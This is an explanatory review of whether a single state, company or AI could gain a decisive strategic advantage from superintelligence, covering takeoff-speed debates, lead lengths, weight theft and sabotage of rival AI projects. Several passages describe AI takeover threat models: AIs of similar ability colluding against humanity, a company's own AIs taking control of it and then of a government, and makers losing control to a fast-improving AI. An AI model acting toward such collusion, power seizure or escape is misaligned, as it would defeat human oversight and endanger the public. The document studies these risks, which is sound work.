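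The cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends, is crucial. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. Pimpale points out that at $100,000 per interceptor, the defender has the advantage instead.

But that example only works if interceptors become a hundred times cheaper. The tenfold fall he forecasts would only make an interceptor cost the same as a missile. The attacker would also need many interceptors for each missile, because at any moment most of those in orbit are over the wrong part of the Earth. An attacker far richer than its victim might be able to afford them anyway.

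Even a tenfold fall in costs is a lot to expect from cheaper cognitive labour alone. Pimpale uses the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend between 28% and 48% of their money on research and development and about another 21% on sales and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still spend the remaining 31% to 51% on building and launching rockets, so total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold fall would also require building and launching costs to drop by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale gives some reasons to expect further savings there, since a satellite instrument that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But his estimate doesn't rely on better robots, and without them people would still do the welding and assembly.

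His scenario would support the existence claim if it worked, and it needs no unknown science. However, satellites and interceptors on this scale would be visible for years before they were ready. Pimpale expects the victim to build more missiles, sabotage the attacker's AI or demand a treaty. The attacker would therefore need a lead that lasts throughout construction, so the scenario gives little support to the idea that a lead of a few months would be enough.

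### Wonder weapons and the armies around them

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, RAND's Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might lead to the sudden emergence of a decisive "wonder weapon". His example was a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack so thorough that the victim could not hit back with a cyberattack of its own.

This is much less than world domination, because a country that had lost its hackers would still have its army and its nuclear missiles. Mitre said that such an advantage could upset the military balance "in key theaters". Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* goes further and says it is "certainly possible" that superintelligence will produce a wonder weapon able to overwhelm any enemy system, but something can be possible and still be unlikely. Fearon, writing for a RAND project,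 instead judged wonder weapons too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack.

Mitre also said, citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz, that adopting a new technology well has historically mattered more than being first to discover it, so the inventor may not be the one to benefit. Britain was the first to use tanks in battle, in 1916. In 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, but the Germans had concentrated theirs in fast divisions with radios and close air support, and France fell in six weeks.

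Fearon describes the same problem for AI. A brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, supplies and a military organisation that knows how to use it, and each involves thousands of decisions by people who disagree. He also guesses that AI will favour the defence on land, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them.

An AI might avoid much of the delay. If it designed the weapon, ran the factories and commanded the robots, it would not have to persuade generals to change their habits or wait for officers to retrain. The factories and robots would still take time to build. These delays don't affect the existence claim, which assumes that the actor already has the working technology, but a scenario set in the first year of superintelligence has to allow time for every stage.

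Defences also improve, which is a strong reason to doubt that a small technological lead would be decisive. But this gives little reason to doubt that some technology could give one actor a decisive advantage, because defenders may not recognise a technology that only one actor has, or may lack the tools to stop it.

### Stated probabilities

Nobody seems to have surveyed experts on whether any possible technology would be decisive. The MIT and Queensland survey of catastrophic risks covered deaths and damage, not control. Kokotajlo's 10% estimate is about a time traveller. He also thought that if the strongest AI faction were as far ahead of the next as the conquistadors were of their victims, it would probably end up ruling the world, but he gave no number. Ngo and Fearon also gave no numbers for their main conclusions.

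A useful survey would have to specify the actor, the size of its lead and what its rivals already have. For example, it could ask how likely a country ten years ahead in every technology would be to disarm Russia without losing a city, then ask the same about a one-year lead. Ngo and Fearon might agree with each other on both questions, since Ngo's claim allows a lead of any length and Fearon is advising governments that expect a close race.

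## Would one actor hold such a technology alone for long enough?

Ngo's existence claim assumes that only one actor has a decisive technology. It leaves open how that actor got it first and how soon rivals would follow. Bostrom reasoned that a slow takeoff would probably leave several projects close together, while a very fast one could leave a single project far ahead. Ngo therefore treats the speed of AI development as the deciding factor. But speed alone doesn't put one actor ahead, because everybody might speed up together.

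### Many small insights or one big jump

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in 2008, which became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden jump in one AI's ability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's summary, in which he expects the jump to take weeks or hours and to leave the AI far smarter than anything else around. The AI could then quickly make advances that would take people decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology.

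Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that makes tools that help improve each other, keeps the best ones to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson doubted that even a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

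Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools improved too little of what his team depended on. They didn't give him better chips, cheaper electricity or cleverer programmers. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for the book, compared this to Amdahl's law, a rule about the speed of computer programs:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Here f is the share of a group's work that an invention speeds up, and n is how many times faster that share becomes. If Engelbart's tools had made a tenth of his team's work 100 times faster, the team would have become only 11% faster overall. An AI that did 99% of the work of AI research 100 times faster would make the research about 50 times faster overall.

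Hanson thought that futurists tend to imagine groups far more self-sufficient than real ones. A project that shares standards with others benefits from their improvements, while a project working alone has to match them all itself. He thought that an AI would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge as well as a good design. Even 20 insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by only about a million, which he didn't think was enough to take over the world. He also saw no sign that so many such insights remained to be found.

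Hanson has kept to this view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he cites research suggesting that most innovation consists of many small advances, with an occasional bigger one. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he says he could change his mind if citations in recent machine learning were unusually concentrated in a few papers. But citations measure a paper's influence on other researchers, which may differ from its effect on what an AI can do. In a 2023 passage quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears*, he describes sudden large advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long as "each quite rare". A reader replied that the first two probably go together, since an AI that could improve itself would also advance suddenly.

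The history of AI since 2008 looks more like Hanson's picture. Several companies have stayed close together, using each other's published research and enormous amounts of text that other people wrote. But human researchers have done most of the research, and Yudkowsky's jump starts when an AI takes over from them, so this history is only weak evidence against such a jump.

Yudkowsky also thought that a close race might not protect people, because AIs of similar ability could agree to move against humanity, in effect as one actor. Hanson replied that large-scale cooperation is hard and depends on laws and other institutions, so the AIs would be reluctant to endanger the institutions they shared with humans.

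### A takeoff that everyone can see

Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. Investors will therefore have put a great deal of money into AI before the most powerful systems arrive, and those systems will enter a world already changing very fast.

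Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently. But rivals, armies and governments would have powerful AI of their own before anyone had a superintelligence. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

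World output may be a poor measure of how much warning rivals would get. A company could use a new AI entirely for its own research, and that would barely affect the economy until the company chose to sell something.

### Thirty years in under four months

Kokotajlo tried to show that one project could win even if Christiano was right. He took up Christiano's remark that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that since industrialisation began, a country 30 years ahead of everybody else could often have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, for example, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have been a strong favourite against the entire world of 1910. If progress becomes 100 times faster, the same lead takes much less time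 to build:

30 years / 100 = 0.3 years, or about three and a half months

At 10 times normal speed, it takes three years. Kokotajlo thought that leads of this length were fairly common in technology.

Kokotajlo also answered the objection that no project can invent more than the rest of the world combined. The leader doesn't need to, because it can use everything that others publish while keeping its own discoveries secret, which gives it more ideas to work with than any single rival. Investors or a government could support it for a few years while it sold little. He expected leaks and spying to increase much less than the pace of research, because the people and institutions involved would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He put the chance that one project would be able to take over the world, in a takeoff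 of this kind, at 30% or more.

In both the comparison with 1939 and the example of a modern United States in the world of 1726, the leader has a whole country's factories and soldiers. A company with better AI would not have these, so it would need a longer lead to have the same effect.

### The mistake Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo later withdrew his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

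Suppose the world produces 30 important ideas in a normal year. A project that is three years ahead then has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and a 30-year lead would mean 900. If progress becomes ten times faster, the world produces 300 ideas a year. A three-year lead now means 900 ideas, as Kokotajlo said, but the project still has only 90, which its rival can match in under four months. Faster progress reduces the number of years ahead a project must be to have a decisive lead, but it shortens the project's actual lead by the same factor.

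The leader can keep its three-year lead only if its secret stock of ideas grows tenfold too. That would happen if every project relied entirely on its own discoveries. Kokotajlo compares this case to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

In practice, a project gets many of its ideas from outside. Kokotajlo imagines that 90% of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries. If the leader gains 300 ideas a year, 270 are public and 30 are its own. If its rival gets the same 270 and finds 27 itself, the leader's advantage grows by only three ideas in a year, from 90 to 93, and it remains about four months ahead. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a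 30-year one during the twentieth century.

A reader told Kokotajlo that the main claim of his original post, that a gradual takeoff can still produce a winner, had survived. Kokotajlo agreed but thought his reasoning now led almost to the opposite conclusion, because leads had a strong automatic tendency to shrink whenever many projects shared in the progress. He still thought a decisive lead was probably more likely in an AI takeoff than in the past, since spying would not speed up as much as research. He guessed that a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead.

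Kokotajlo also found that he and Christiano disagreed less than he had thought. Christiano accepted that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo was imagining a company that gained control of the American government, not one that went to war with it. The company would do this through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, probably after its own AIs had gained control of it. It would then have a state's army and industry as well as its own lead in AI.

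### What today's leads are worth

Current leads in AI are short. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, which anybody can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. It also found that the median stay at the top of its capability index, which combines results from many tests, was about seven weeks. These figures only roughly measure the gap between projects, because a company may have a better unreleased model.

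The value of such a lead in a very fast takeoff depends on which of Kokotajlo's two cases applies:

| Lead today | Value at 100 times the speed, if the lead stays equally long | Length at 100 times the speed, if the leader gains no extra ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 33 years of progress at today's pace | 29 hours |
| Seven weeks | 13 years of progress at today's pace | 12 hours |

The gap between 33 years and 29 hours is so wide that knowing today's lead is of little use without knowing how much of the leader's progress will be its own. That share could rise sharply if AI systems do the research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human, with 10,000 copies running at once. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think the first state to do this might stay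 ahead for years, or indefinitely.

Because the copies would work in private, a project like this would depend much less on published research, so it would be more like the two cars without the wind. But a rival that automated its own research four months later could still follow four months behind. To increase its lead in time, the leader would need another advantage, such as many more chips, better research methods or a way to slow the rival down.

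### From a better model to a weapon

A project that leads in AI models still has to turn its lead into a working technology. In 2008 Yudkowsky considered a race among a hundred groups to build self-copying nanotechnology, in which one group succeeds a week before the rest. Its replicators would multiply exponentially, but he pointed out that "a replibot advantage doesn't equate to a weapons advantage". The group would have to design and debug the weapons or surveillance devices for the replicators to build, which might take much longer than a week.

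He added that self-replication comes in degrees. A machine might make half of its own parts, then 90%, then 99%, and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. By the time one country had a complete replicator, others might have almost complete ones, and everyone would still have nuclear missiles. Yudkowsky was therefore willing to believe that nanotechnology could develop gradually without giving any state a sudden advantage.

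Yudkowsky thought that the race would become much less stable once very fast minds had nanotechnology factories. If simulated human researchers ran at 10,000 times human speed, a lead of 50 minutes would give them about a year of extra thinking, and they could use nanotechnology to build whatever they invented almost immediately. Today, an inventor with a better battery has to wait for somebody to build a factory. He doubted that even the Soviet Union could have conquered the world with one modern computer in 1950, because it would have lacked the industry to make the chips.

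For as long as building things takes time, the period in which the leader has a weapon to itself is:

A = h + R − L

The time the leader has the weapon to itself equals its head start plus the rival's development time, minus its own development time. If the head start is four months and both sides need a year of experiments and construction, the leader has the weapon to itself for four months. If the rival has better factories and needs only nine months, the leader has one month. If the rival needs two years, the leader has 16 months. The rival may also save time by learning from the leader's success which approach works.

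Whether four months is long enough depends on the technology. Airborne replicators that were ready to release would need far less time. A shield of thousands of missile interceptors might take longer than four months just to install. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not gain control of the world.

### Theft, trade and slow armies

A rival could catch up sooner by stealing the leader's work. An AI model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, are stored in a computer file, so one theft can give a rival the results of years of secret research. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) reports RAND's finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to keep determined states from stealing weights. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn that very strict security may discourage talented researchers from joining and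 tends to concentrate the project in one place, where a single attack could destroy it.

A thief still needs enough chips to run the model and enough skill to improve it. If the leader's AI is getting better every week, the stolen copy will soon be out of date, and the thief may have to steal again from a project that is now alert to theft. Theft therefore threatens a lead most when progress is slow enough for the stolen model to remain useful. In a very fast takeoff, the biggest threat to the lead might be a spy who stays inside the project.

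A secretive leader might also run short of money, because it would not sell its best inventions while its rivals sold theirs and reinvested the profits. This pressure would be strongest in a booming economy, where a fortune that could pay for the best research one year might look small the next. But AI companies already earn money by selling their models' answers over the internet, without handing over the weights or revealing most of their methods. A government could also pay for a project out of taxes.

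In *Engines of Power* (2023), the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe gave a different reason to expect rivals to keep up. They argued that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change warfare broadly but slowly, partly because armies depend on the skills and industries that develop around them in the civilian economy. Countries with a strong industrial base in the technology benefit most, whether or not they invented it. Katzke and Futerman draw on this work to argue that if AI improves gradually, its benefits will spread across borders, and no country will pull far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage.

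Electricity is an imperfect comparison because a sufficiently capable AI could plan its own installation, which should shorten the delay. Ding and Dafoe's pattern also applies poorly to a single device like the atomic bomb, which changed the military balance as soon as a few aircraft could carry it.

### Stopping the leader

Rivals who can't catch up might try to stop the leader instead. Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly drastic ways to do this. Spies would first find out what the project was doing. Hackers, or insiders bribed or blackmailed by a foreign state, could then damage the training data or the weights so that the finished AI performed poorly. If that failed, the rival could attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think burying a data centre would take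 three to five times as long as building a normal one, and that hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. If a superintelligence could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival has good reason to attack before the project is finished, perhaps with a limited strike that it hopes won't start a full war. The leader could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know how close the project was, or expected to win the race. In the first case, there would be no reason to race. The second is unlikely because a huge project is hard to hide, and in the third, the race would be so close that nobody would have time to be careful. They conclude that states would do better to agree not to build a superintelligence and to check that everyone complies.

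However, governments have often let a rival's weapons programme succeed. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but China tested its first bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Attacking an American or Chinese data centre would be much more dangerous for the attacker.

Secret sabotage carries less risk but is less of a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong by themselves, so sabotage can easily pass for an accident. But a company that blames its failure on bad luck will probably try again. To frighten it into stopping, the rival has to make clear that it is willing to attack, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out in advance how they would escalate.

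The rival also has to decide when to act. The same data centre might both serve ordinary customers and train a dangerous model, so Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to help states tell the difference. If AI improves gradually, no single improvement may ever seem worth a war, and if it improves suddenly, the warning may come too late. Sabotage seems most likely to work between these extremes, when rivals can see the leader pulling away and still have months to respond.

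A leader that wants to escape both imitation and attack therefore has reason to move as fast as possible. Katzke and Futerman argue that the AI's makers are also most likely to lose control of it when they move this fast, because they would have very little time to develop new safeguards as it improved. If they lost control, the AI would have the lead, and the state that built it would be one of its rivals.
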